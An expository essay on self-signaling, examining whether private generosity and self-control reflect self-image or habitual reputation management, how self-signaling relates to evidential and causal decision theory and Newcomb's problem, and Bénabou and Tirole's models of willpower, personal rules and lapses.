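Most of these studies assume that when nobody is watching, a person who protects her image must be protecting it in her own eyes. Wolff (2025) rejects this assumption in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, arguing that people learn how to maintain a good reputation in everyday life and keep behaving the same way in an unfamiliar laboratory. Someone who leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never visit again may be following a habit that has served her well elsewhere.

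Wolff (2022) had developed the argument in a doctoral thesis. Natural selection favors behavior that improves survival and reproduction, so Wolff argues that the mind cannot be designed to improve its self-image for its own sake. Wolff also denies that there is a self, apart from a person's thoughts, feelings and experiences, that a self-image could represent, and concludes that the self-image people want is really the reputation they want. Anonymity would not remove the concern for reputation if people act from habit or have internalized a code of conduct. Rewards and punishments from other people would have shaped their beliefs and intuitions in the same way.

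Wolff's argument from evolution could be right about why people came to care about their self-image without ruling out self-signaling. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar provides energy, but someone who drinks a diet soda still wants the sweet taste, although the soda provides almost no energy. Similarly, people may have evolved to care about their self-image because this usually protected their reputation, but now care about it for its own sake. The argument from habit is stronger because it offers a different explanation of what people are doing when they choose.

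Bénabou and Henkel discuss several threats to studies of self-image and remedies for them. Participants may be confused, so researchers add a control condition that is equally confusing but unrelated to self-image. They may guess what the experimenter wants, so some researchers tell them outright what to expect and check whether this changes their behavior. They may worry about other people's opinions, so researchers make their choices anonymous. But habit still weakens the evidence from these studies, because a habit can continue under anonymity even when the reason for it has gone.

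Evidence that people respond to what an act implies about their character also leaves the question open. Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues, in *Self-Signaling in Moral Voting*, studied a Swiss referendum on subsidies for farmers who leave the horns on their cattle. They found that a message could raise support by making a Yes vote a stronger sign of good character. Dubé, Luo and Fang (2015), in *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, studied offers of discounted movie tickets sent to cell phone customers in China, some of which included a donation to charity for each ticket sold. Bénabou and Henkel report that with moderately large donations, discounts beyond a certain size made people less likely to buy, apparently because a bargain is poor evidence of generosity. The votes and purchases were private, but a habit of managing reputation could have produced the same results, because people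 know that others admire a good cause more than a bargain.

A better test would compare private choices with public ones. If people are generous in private only out of a leftover concern for reputation, they should be no more generous there than in front of a real audience that admires generosity. Bénabou and Henkel describe two experiments with results closer to the opposite. In one, in Pakistan, between a quarter and a third of the men gave up about a fifth of a day's wage rather than anonymously tick a box thanking the United States government, and fewer refused when their answers were public. In the other, customers who could name their own price paid more anonymously than when they had to pay the seller directly.

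Bénabou and Henkel explain the second result by arguing that paying well while being watched is weaker evidence of one's generosity. Wolff's account explains it less well, since the seller is the kind of person whose opinion should matter. The interpretation of the Pakistani result depends on what the men thought their audience would approve of. If they expected others to think turning down the money was foolish, a concern for reputation could also explain why fewer refused in public.

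Other evidence suggests that reputation matters more than self-image, even if both matter. Nicolas Bottan and colleagues asked Americans to make hypothetical choices about their own income, other people's incomes and what others believed they earned. They estimated that people valued their self-image at most 19 percent as much as their image in the eyes of others. Bénabou and Henkel think the method may underestimate how much people value self-image, partly because people could raise their relative position only by making everyone else poorer.

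The most direct way to distinguish self-signaling from a habit of managing reputation would be to give people a private, trustworthy test of whether they are generous. Self-signaling requires a person to be unsure of her type, so if the test showed that she was generous, she would learn nothing more from giving and would have less reason to give. A habit of protecting her reputation should continue, because nobody else would know the result and her reputation would still depend on what she did.

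None of the experiments described here did exactly this, but a study of bank customers in Indonesia by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues came fairly close. Customers wanted a "platinum" credit card more than an ordinary card with the same benefits. Those who had first described a recent experience that made them proud had higher self-esteem and less interest in the platinum card. Describing the experience did not raise their standing with anyone who might see the card, which favors self-image over reputation as the explanation. But thinking about a success may have made them feel more secure about what other people thought of them, and the experience did not have to involve wealth or status.

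## Is self-signaling what evidential decision theory recommends?

People who give in private so that they can think well of themselves let evidence about themselves influence a choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational because they disagree about how to judge an act that is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory judges it by how good the world is likely to be, given that one does it. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, sums up the evidential rule as advice to give yourself good news about the world. Self-signalers seem to follow that advice, so they may look like evidential decision theorists whose news is about themselves.

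Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Both theories reject this reasoning, because studying raises his chance of passing. They can disagree when an act is a sign of an outcome but doesn't influence it. Similarly, if a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, although the first toss doesn't influence the second.

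Let w(x,s) be the total value to an agent of doing x when the world is in state s. Evidential theory scores an act by

$$\mathrm{EDT}(x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,w(x,s),$$

and causal theory scores it by

$$\mathrm{CDT}(x)=\sum_k p(k)\,w(x,k).$$

The causal formula follows the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 version. Each k is a full account of which things the agent cares about depend on what she does now, and how, and which don't. Her probabilities for these accounts are the same whichever act she is considering, whereas in the evidential formula the probability of a state changes with the act.

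Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 10 to being good and 0 to being bad, and restraint lowers her utility by 3. She thinks her chance of being good is 0.9 given that she shows restraint and 0.2 given that she indulges. Under evidential decision theory, the expected utility of restraint is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and that of indulgence is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the theory recommends restraint.

However, restraint cannot make her good, so causal decision theory uses the same probability of being good, p, for both acts. Restraint scores 10p − 3 and indulgence scores 10p, so indulgence is better by 3 whatever p is.

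With the same numbers and λ set to 1, the self-signaling formula also gives 6 for restraint and 2 for indulgence. This makes self-signaling easy to confuse with evidential decision theory, but the match depends on every type losing the same amount of utility from restraint.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of the dispute between the two theories concerns a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected her to take both.

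| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the expected value under evidential theory is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Evidential theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Causal theory recommends taking both however good the predictor is, because the million is already there or not, and taking both adds $1,000 either way.

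One-boxers point out that people like them tend to end up rich. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can still agree that anyone who expects to face it should train herself to take one box, since the training could influence the prediction. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 40 percent of philosophers favored taking both boxes and about 31 percent favored taking one.

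A choice can have this structure without a predictor. Suppose two people who know they think alike must each decide, without any contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but her own cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, so evidential theory recommends cooperating. It would also recommend voting in Quattrone and Tversky's imaginary election if party supporters were going to decide it.

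In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) gave a version of Newcomb's problem to ordinary people. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, they described the predictor as a computer program that used a database of earlier choices, so that nobody would think their choice could affect a prediction made earlier. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky attributed the preference for one box to "quasi-magical thinking," in which people act as if they could influence something even though they don't really believe they can.

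*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments with opposite results. In both, a game show host offered participants $1,000, and they already had $1 million in the bank if a machine had predicted they would refuse. Refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84.8 percent of 99 people refused, but in the second only 33.7 percent of 92 did. The second description added that the machine based its predictions on information it had collected before the show. Participants in the second experiment also had to work out what they would get if the machine was wrong, while those in the first were asked only about correct predictions.

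The researchers think these extra questions mattered most, because they drew attention to the fact that a person's choice could not affect whether the million was there. But the two experiments also recruited people from different websites, and each excluded 71 percent of its participants, mostly for failing checks on attention and understanding. The results show that answers to Newcomb's problem depend heavily on how it is presented, so Shafir and Tversky's 65 percent is a poor estimate of how many people naturally reason as evidential theory recommends.

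The participants also imagined waking up the next morning unable to remember what they had done, and said whether they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000 or refused it. A causal theorist who would take the $1,000 should still hope to hear that she had refused it, since she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. The philosopher James Joyce explains why people feel torn by the problem by distinguishing good news from good choices in this way. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money also preferred to learn that they had taken it. Perhaps they hoped to learn that they had been sensible, which would be good news about themselves.

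### The Calvinist and the news

The Calvinist believer faces a similar choice. For him, election by God corresponds to the million dollars, and the pleasure of sinning to the $1,000. A sin is pleasant whether or not God has chosen him, and it cannot change God's mind. Causal theory therefore recommends sinning, if he cares only about pleasure and salvation. Evidential theory recommends virtue, because the elect tend to live virtuously and heaven is worth far more than the pleasure of any sin.

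Lewis objected that evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news." On this objection, the believer arranges to receive a good sign about something he can't control. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known version of evidential theory in the 1960s, had seen no difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as something to do. Jeffrey wrote that the agent can choose which news to receive, "for he makes the news."

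Suppose that every past believer who thought this argument through went to heaven if they chose virtue and to hell if they chose sin. An evidential theorist would say that the next believer has no reason to expect to be an exception. A causal theorist can accept this record and reply that the sinners would have gone to hell anyway, so they would only have missed out on some pleasure by choosing virtue. The two sides agree about what happened and what caused it, so more evidence of this kind cannot settle their disagreement.

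Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes how evidential theorists have answered such cases. Their replies range from simply insisting on taking one box to arguing that evidential theory, properly applied by an ideal agent, recommends taking both.

### The tickle defense

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in the early 1980s by arguing that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing new about herself from her acts, because those beliefs and desires cause the acts. If restraint is a sign of goodness only because good people have different desires, and she already knows her desires, she learns nothing more about whether she is good by showing restraint. Philosophers call this the "tickle defense" because it relies on some feeling, or tickle, that she can notice before she acts.

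In the language of probability, her knowledge of her desires screens off the evidence from her act:

$$p(\text{good}\mid \text{desires, restraint})=p(\text{good}\mid \text{desires, indulgence}).$$

If both probabilities are 0.8, for example, restraint scores 5 and indulgence scores 8 under evidential theory. Indulgence has the same 3-point advantage under causal theory.

The defense works for the Calvinist if election affects his behavior only by giving him a love of virtue that he can feel. He can then examine that feeling, and he will learn nothing more about whether he is elect by resisting a particular sin. But if election also affects how he reasons about whether to sin, his feelings beforehand don't give him all the evidence, and he will still learn something from his decision.

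The tickle defense doesn't apply to the self-signaling agent, because she can't read her own desires. She therefore still learns about her type from her act, and evidential decision theory still recommends restraint. Lewis raised this objection in general terms. He argued that a theory of rational choice should also give the right advice to people who don't know their own desires.

Partial self-knowledge may not be enough either. Suppose she initially thinks she is as likely to show restraint as to indulge, which puts her probability of being good at 0.55. Introspection then raises it to 0.9. If she has learned about her type but nothing else about what she will do, restraint would raise the probability further, to 0.985, and indulgence would lower it to about 0.65. That difference is worth 3.4 to her, so evidential theory still recommends giving up 3 for restraint. If introspection had raised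 the probability to 0.95, the difference would be worth only 2.0, and both theories would recommend indulgence. In this example, she has to be nearly certain of her type before the defense works.

Paul Horwich pointed out that even someone who knows her desires may not know how they lead to her choices, so the choices can still surprise her. Eells responded with a version of the defense in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates. Sobel replied that this doesn't make the theories agree in every case, and that when evidential theory gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason.

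In 2023, Simon Huttegger worked out how deliberation could lead evidential and causal decision theory to agree in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that they may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does. A self-signaling agent is in a similar position even without a predictor, because her type influences her decisions in ways she can't detect.

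### Ratifiable acts and functional decision theory

Jeffrey came to agree that the evidential formula could give the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. His remedy was to choose only "ratifiable" acts, which still look best once the person has decided on them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. In the notation used above, an act x is ratifiable if, for every alternative y,

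$$\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,w(x,k)\;\ge\;\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,w(y,k).$$

Both sides use the beliefs the agent would have after deciding on x. A woman who has decided on restraint assigns probability 0.9 to being good. With that belief held fixed, restraint is worth 6 and indulgence 9, so restraint is not ratifiable. If she has decided to indulge, the probability is 0.2. Indulgence is then worth 2 and restraint −1, so indulgence is ratifiable. Similarly, someone who has decided to take one box expects to find the million in it, and would then do better to take both.

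Some problems have no ratifiable act. In one, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and is good at predicting where he will be. If he decides to stay in Damascus, he has reason to think he would be safer in Aleppo, and if he decides to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think he would be safer in Damascus. Flipping a coin is ratifiable if Death cannot predict how it will land, but that option isn't always available.

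Other problems have too many ratifiable acts. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who rewards people for doing what it predicted. The first act is worth 1 if the demon predicted it, the second is worth 2 if the demon predicted it, and either is worth nothing if the prediction was wrong. The agent is certain that the demon's prediction is correct and 90 percent sure that it predicted the first act. Evidential theory recommends the second act, because 2 is more than 1. Causal theory recommends the first, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 2. Both acts are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's rule does not settle the disagreement.

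Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does not always make evidential theory agree with causal theory. Joyce argues that even when it does, the reason for wanting a ratifiable act depends on causal ideas, which Jeffrey had hoped to avoid.

Skyrms also shows that whether causal and evidential decision theory disagree can depend on what the agent knows about herself. If she knows that she will maximize causal expected utility, and knows how she would break any tie, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, this means she is certain to take both boxes. Taking one box then has probability zero, so its evidential expected utility is undefined and the two theories no longer disagree. They still disagree for an agent who can't foresee her own choice.

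Another way out is functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and evaluates it by what else would be different if the output were different. An accurate predictor presumably models the person's procedure, so a different choice would go with a different prediction, and the theory recommends taking one box. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* presents a forerunner that also recommends one box but agrees with causal theory about "Solomon's problem," in which a hidden trait leads both to a tempting act and to a harm that the act does not cause.

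The cold-water experiment resembles Solomon's problem, because an inborn heart type does not depend on how a student reasons about the test. Under functional decision theory, she therefore has no reason to endure the cold longer just to get a good sign. The same probably applies to Calvinism, since Calvin taught that God chose the elect "totally irrespective of human merit," and God would not need a model of anyone's decisions to do that. The theory's implications are less clear if the hidden trait is part of the decision procedure itself, as willpower might be.

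### Where the hidden type enters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing self-signaling with evidential decision theory. In their model, an agent's actual type helps determine her choice through outcome utility, whereas the evidential formula contains only her beliefs about her type.

This makes no difference if every type loses 3 by showing restraint. But suppose the 3 is an average, and a good type loses 2 while a bad type loses 12. Someone who shows restraint is good with probability 0.9, so the expected loss from restraint is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3, as before. The table compares the scores with λ again set to 1.

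| | Restraint | Indulgence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory, either type | 9 − 3 = 6 | 2 | Restraint |
| Self-signaling, good type | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 | Restraint |
| Self-signaling, bad type | 9 − 12 = −3 | 2 | Indulgence |

Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice to a good woman and a bad woman who have the same beliefs. If everyone in their position followed that recommendation, everyone would show restraint, and restraint would no longer be evidence of goodness. The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 must therefore come from people who choose in some other way.

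Self-signaling can produce its own evidence, because the two types choose differently and so the choice reveals the agent's type. In this example, there is a separating equilibrium in which restraint is worth 8 to the good type and −2 to the bad type, while indulgence is worth 0 to both. The good type therefore chooses restraint and the bad type indulges.

Causal theory, as philosophers usually state it, also leaves out the hidden type. In that theory, people act on their beliefs and desires and average over anything they don't know, including how hard restraint will be for them. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model, unlike in either theory, a fact the agent doesn't know about her own tastes directly affects her choice. This makes sense as a description of how people behave but would be useless as advice, because nobody can follow a rule that depends on something she can't find out.

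An evidential theorist should also use all her evidence, including evidence that she wants reassurance. An agent who takes her acts at face value ignores that motive, so her probabilities are wrong even by evidential theory's standards. If Prelec and Bodner are right that most people take their acts at face value, ordinary self-signaling is not what evidential theory recommends.

### Is good news a reason to act?

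Whether people should care what their choices reveal is a separate question. Prelec argues that professionals who advise on large decisions should take diagnostic value seriously. An adviser traditionally helps a client discover her values by discussing hypothetical choices, then recommends the act that best serves those values. This method fails if only real choices can reveal them.

Prelec thinks societies may know themselves even less well than individuals do. A constitution may forbid torture and imprisonment without trial, but nobody can be sure the country will respect those protections until an emergency tests them. Official statements of its values don't help much, because officials have an incentive to make the country look good. Prelec therefore suggests that the adviser explain what each option would reveal and leave the decision to the client.

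Only a free choice is revealing in this way. A former smoker learns nothing about his future from a cigarette that someone forces him to smoke at gunpoint.

Bovens replies with an example about a Californian garden, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It usually rains in winter, and people mostly turn on their sprinklers in summer. Rain alone gives a bush a 5/6 chance of flowering, a sprinkler alone gives it a 1/6 chance, and both together make it certain to flower. If you see that someone has turned on a sprinkler, it is probably summer and the bush has only about a 1/6 chance. If the sprinkler is off, it is probably winter and the chance is about 5/6. This difference of about 2/3 makes a running sprinkler bad news, but turning one on raises the chance of flowers by 1/6 in either season.

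Bovens compares a sin to the sprinkler, election to winter, and going to heaven to rain. Seeing himself sin would be bad news for the Calvinist, but sinning makes him slightly better off whether or not he is chosen. If he added the value of the act to the value of the news, as Prelec's formula seems to recommend, he would get 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2 and abstain. Bovens, who accepts causal decision theory, considers this irrational. A gardener who reasoned the same way would leave the bush dry in July so that the garden looked as it does in winter.

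Bovens allows that abstaining from an act may be rational when the act has further effects. One cigarette may weaken a smoker's resolve. A country that abandons its orphans may come to think of itself as heartless and do less for other people in need. A Calvinist who sins may lose his peace of mind, which matters to him even if his fate is already settled.

Anyone who allows for peace of mind has accepted most of what Prelec needs. In Prelec's model, diagnostic utility is a feeling that a person's act causes. In the garden example, the news has value only for what it indicates about the bush. Bovens acknowledges that the diagnostic utility in the example does not exactly match Prelec's definition. Weber had also described good works as a way of "getting rid of the fear of damnation," which they can do even if they can't earn salvation.

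Causal theory can therefore recommend self-signaling to someone who cares enough about how she will feel. Suppose the woman in the first example would get m units of peace of mind from complete confidence in her goodness, and proportionally less from partial confidence. Restraint leaves her confidence 0.7 higher than indulgence would, so the added peace of mind outweighs the 3 units she gives up if m is more than about 4.3. Her wish to be good doesn't affect this calculation, because restraint has no effect on whether she is good.

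Only one of the two reasons for restraint remains if she is about to take a drug that will immediately erase her memory of what she does. Restraint will then bring her no peace of mind, so she has no reason to choose it under causal theory or for reassurance. Under evidential theory, restraint still scores 6 and indulgence 2, because restraint is just as good a sign whether or not she remembers it.

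## Does self-signaling help an agent keep its resolutions?

Someone who remembers keeping a resolution yesterday may be more willing to try again today, so self-signaling could be useful even to a person who gets no pleasure from a good self-image. It would be most useful to people with present bias, who give extra weight to what happens now.

Suppose a doctoral student counts anything that happens later at half its value. On Friday she considers writing through Saturday afternoon. She rates the fatigue as a loss of 4 and the progress, which she will enjoy later, as a gain of 6. Both are in the future, so she halves both and plans to write, because 3 is more than 2. By Saturday afternoon the fatigue is in the present and counts for the full 4, while the progress still counts for only 3, so she stops.

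### Each choice as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. If the student keeps writing this afternoon, she has a net loss of 1. But suppose she thinks writing now means she will also write on the next two Saturdays. Each of those is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her, or 1 after halving, so all three afternoons together are worth −1 + 2 = 1 and she keeps writing.

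But she could quit today and still write on every later Saturday. She has reason to count the later days only if quitting today makes her more likely to quit then. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, find Ainslie unclear about why it would. His remarks suggest that people are unsure of their own willpower and predict what they will do from what they have done. He thought a single choice matters most to people who have lapsed often enough to know that self-control is a problem, but not so often that they have given up hope.

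Kirby and Guastello tested whether linking choices makes people more patient. For each participant, they found two sums of money that produced present bias. The person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. The participants then faced the immediate choice again, knowing that they would get the same choice four more times at ten-day intervals and could decide differently each time. Knowing this, 33 percent switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also told participants that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones, 46 percent switched, though the difference was not statistically significant. When participants had to make all five choices at once, 84 percent chose to wait.

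Some participants may have switched because they were nearly indifferent between the two sums. But the experiment suggests that people treat a present choice as a sign of how they will choose later, and that this helps some of them wait.

### The student's weekend

Bénabou and Tirole explain why the forecast could be correct. In their model, a person chooses each morning for two days between an easy pleasure and a task that will need willpower. If she starts the task, she decides in the afternoon whether to carry on.

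Suppose the student can watch television all day, which is worth 4 to her in immediate pleasure. If she writes only in the morning, she makes progress worth 7. A full day of writing produces progress worth 13, minus 4 for afternoon fatigue, for a total of 9. When she plans in advance, a full day of writing is therefore her best option, and half a day is better than none.

She knows she has present bias in the morning, but she doesn't know how strong-willed she will be in the afternoon. If she is strong-willed, she will give the future its full weight and carry on, because 6 is more than 4. If she is weak-willed, she will again give the future half its weight and stop.

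On Sunday morning, television counts for 4. Writing counts for half of 9, or 4.5, if she is strong-willed, and half of 7, or 3.5, if she is weak-willed. She therefore starts writing only if she thinks she is at least 50 percent likely to be strong-willed. She knows how much she wants to watch television, but her decision depends on what she will want that afternoon, which she can't feel yet.

She felt the temptation on Saturday afternoon, but Bénabou and Tirole assume that she no longer remembers how strong it was. They cite evidence that people are bad at recalling past pain, craving and exhaustion. People also have a motive to misremember, since they would like to have been strong-willed. She can more easily check what she did on Saturday, by seeing whether the pages are there.

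A weak-willed student who is tired on Saturday afternoon therefore has a new reason to continue. If she stops, she will conclude on Sunday that she is weak-willed and watch television, which is worth 4. If she continues, she may start writing on Sunday and get at least half a day's work done, worth 7. The difference of 3 counts for 1.5 after halving, more than the 1 she loses by continuing.

Her opinion of herself on Saturday morning determines how well this works, as the table shows.

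| Confidence that she is strong-willed | Starts writing on Saturday | Carries on that afternoon if weak-willed | Starts on Sunday after a full Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | – | – |
| 25% | Yes | One time in three | Two times in three |
| 40% | Yes | Two times in three | Two times in three |
| 60% | Yes | Always | Always |

Confidence helps the student much as it does in the moral placebo effect, but she protects her self-image only because it will get her to her desk on Sunday. She doesn't need to enjoy thinking well of herself.

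Self-signaling can therefore benefit a person who interprets her own acts correctly. At 60 percent confidence, the student would work all Saturday whatever her type, so she learns nothing from doing it and is still 60 percent confident on Sunday. But if she is weak-willed, her Saturday was worth 9 instead of 7.

### Diaries and strict parents

The student's fear of a lapse depends on how likely she is to remember it. Let c be the afternoon's fatigue, β the weight that a weak-willed person gives to the future, and m the chance that she will remember a lapse. Write B, b and a for the values of a full day's progress, half a day's progress and television. If she is sure to start on Sunday unless she remembers a lapse, she carries on when

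$$c-\beta(B-b)\;\le\;\beta\,m\,(b-a).$$

With the numbers above, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.5m, so m must be at least two-thirds. If she forgot half of her lapses, she would stop every Saturday.

Self-signaling gives people a reason to keep a diary or put the money for each purpose in its own envelope, although neither prevents them from breaking a rule. Ainslie noted that patients who record their impulsive acts commit fewer of them. A person who has just lapsed would rather not write it down, but Bénabou and Tirole argue that she doesn't have to. If she reliably records her successes, and inventing a convincing one takes too much effort, she can later infer from a blank page that she lapsed.

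Outside control has the opposite effect. If a supervisor forces the student to write all Saturday, she learns nothing about her willpower. At 40 percent confidence, she then watches television on Sunday. If she had chosen to write all Saturday, she would have started work on Sunday two times in three. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that control helps people with very little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to the most confident. They use the same reasoning to explain why strict parents can leave their children with less self-control, and why people relapse after others have kept them off a drug for a long time.

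Bénabou and Tirole's student observes her type for an afternoon and then forgets it, whereas a person in Bodner and Prelec's model can't observe hers even while she is choosing. A perfect memory for feelings would therefore end the student's self-signaling but make no difference to Bodner and Prelec's agent. Because Bénabou and Tirole's model relies on forgetting, it suits diets and other resolutions that last for weeks better than it suits the cold-water experiment.

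### How much more often do Tom and Harry abstain?

Prelec and Bodner apply their model to self-control using Tom and Harry, the two men tempted by a casual affair. Each man's temptation is the sum of his lasting appetite for affairs and the attraction of this particular occasion, and he can't tell how much comes from each. Both parts range from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and he indulges if their sum is above some threshold.

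For example, suppose the risk and trouble of an affair reduce its utility by 0.2. A man with no concern for his self-image would indulge whenever the temptation exceeded 0.2, which is 98 percent of the time. Tom, who dislikes the appetite itself, gives diagnostic utility a weight of 1. His threshold rises to 0.57, and he indulges 84 percent of the time. Harry minds only how often he will have affairs in future. With the same weight, his threshold rises to about 0.41, and he indulges 92 percent of the time. Harry responds less because he nearly always gives in, so he can't expect one refusal to change his forecast of future affairs much.

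Both men know they are acting partly to get good news about themselves, and this motive still helps them abstain. But a higher threshold affects their opinions of themselves differently. It makes Tom think worse of his appetite after either choice, because he would expect almost anyone with that threshold to abstain, and indulging means his appetite is probably very strong. It improves Harry's forecast after either choice, because a man with a high threshold will seldom indulge even if his appetite is strong.

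Prelec and Bodner doubt that self-signaling amounts to a theory of self-control. Their agent weighs one pleasure against another and does the right thing "smoothly, without strain," whereas most people find it hard to stick to a diet. The wish for good news about oneself can also discourage a sensible choice. A lonely man may put off joining a dating service because joining would be painful evidence that he couldn't find a partner without one. He then needs willpower to overcome his self-signaling.

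### Investing in an identity

People also do things that will later remind them who they are. Bénabou and Henkel, drawing on Bénabou and Tirole's *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), describe how this can escalate. The more a person has invested in a career, a religion or a family, the more she wants to believe she values it, and she can support that belief by investing more.

Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she loves the law, and her career is worth the number of years she has put into it multiplied by that probability. After ten years, it is worth 5. Working through her vacation would add the equivalent of another year. The work subtracts 2 from her payoff if she doesn't love the law and nothing if she does. If she takes the vacation, she will conclude that she doesn't love the law, and her career will be worth nothing to her. So she works, and if she doesn't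 love the law, she ends up with 0.5 × 11 − 2 = 3.5. She would have had 5 if she could have taken the vacation without drawing any conclusion from it. After only two years, a lawyer who didn't love the law would work through just half of her vacations, because she would have less to lose by taking them.

Bénabou and Henkel call this escalation an "identity trap" when it makes a person's life worse overall. But it can be useful if her faith in her work gets her to persist with something worthwhile that she would otherwise abandon. Bénabou and Tirole also use the theory to explain taboos. A person refuses to calculate how much money she would take to betray a friend because she would learn something unwelcome about herself just by doing the calculation.

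### Rules without exceptions

A sensible resolution allows for exceptions, such as not jogging in a thunderstorm. Bénabou and Tirole therefore add easy and hard days to their model. On easy days a strong-willed person always holds out, and on hard days a weak-willed one always gives in, which leaves four possible rules.

| Rule | Strong-willed person on a hard day | Weak-willed person on an easy day |
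|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Holds out |
| Bright line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best one. A confident person can keep to it if she will clearly remember whether the day was hard. If she stays at home during a storm, she later attributes this to the storm, and her opinion of her willpower doesn't change.

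The flexible rule fails if a jogger can always persuade herself afterward that the weather was bad. A weak-willed jogger would then use that excuse on mild days, so even a real storm would no longer fully excuse her. A strong-willed jogger may go out in the storm to prove that she isn't making excuses. Easy excuses can therefore make weak-willed people more lax and strong-willed people more rigid. Bénabou and Tirole consider this prediction new and testable.

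The compulsive rule leaves the strong-willed person worse off for her rigidity and doesn't help the weak-willed person. Bénabou and Tirole apply it to workaholics and people with anorexia. These people may seem to care too much about the future, but in the model they are afraid of caring too little. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that a person with anorexia would typically be better off if she could forget about controlling her weight. This claim is based on the model's logic, and anorexia surely has other causes.

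Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. Kivetz and Simonson asked people to choose in advance what they would receive if they won a lottery. About 25 percent chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over at least as much cash, although they could have used the cash to buy it. Only 8 percent chose grocery credit over cash. Those who chose the luxury said they would otherwise have spent the cash on something like the rent. Ordinary present bias should not make people need to commit to a luxury in advance, because it already inclines them to indulge.

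### After a lapse

The student's fear of a lapse stops helping her once she lapses. If strong-willed people always carry on, stopping once proves she is weak-willed. She then watches television all Sunday, although half a day's writing would have been worth 3 more to her. Later good behavior can't restore her confidence, because the probability that she is strong-willed is now zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

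Dal Bó and Terviö (2008), in *Self-Esteem, Moral Capital, and Wrongdoing*, follow this process over an unlimited series of temptations. They imagine someone such as an official who is offered bribes. A good official always refuses, and a bad one may give in even when she tries not to. Suppose a bad official who tries to refuse succeeds four times in five. If she begins 50 percent sure that she is good, ten refusals in a row raise this to 90 percent, but accepting one bribe reduces it to zero. She then has no self-image left to protect and stops trying. Dal Bó and Terviö infer that a period of hardship can increase corruption long after the hardship ends, until a new generation replaces the officials who gave in.

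The official knows what she intends, so she can't treat the intention as evidence about herself and needs another reason to try to refuse the bribe. If she tries, she has a 90 percent chance of refusing and becoming 56 percent sure that she is good, and a 10 percent chance of accepting and learning that she is bad. If she doesn't try, her type decides whether she refuses, and she is equally likely to end up certain that she is good or certain that she is bad. Her average belief that she is good is 50 percent either way, but trying makes the worst news less likely. She will therefore give up a bribe for the sake of her self-image only if she dislikes risking it.

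All this assumes that a person's type never changes. Suppose that each month, regardless of behavior, a strong-willed person has a one in ten chance of becoming weak-willed, and vice versa. Strong-willed people always keep their resolutions, and weak-willed people keep them in half of all months. A woman who has just lapsed knows that she was weak-willed, but a month later there is a 10 percent chance that she is strong-willed. If she then keeps her resolution for four months in a row, her confidence that she is strong-willed rises to 73 percent. This gives her a reason to start again that she would not have if her type were fixed.

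Drift also means that she has to keep proving herself. However long she goes without a lapse, her confidence stays below about 90 percent, and half a year without any test of her will would reduce it from there to about 60 percent. If a person's type were fixed, a lifetime of behavior should leave her little to learn from her next act, yet Prelec and Bodner were puzzled that they knew of no evidence that people care less about such signs as they grow older. Drift may explain this. They remark that anyone who has given a bad lecture knows how easily the latest performance outweighs a long record. Giving the latest performance that much weight would be reasonable if ability drifted, although people may also just give recent events too much weight.

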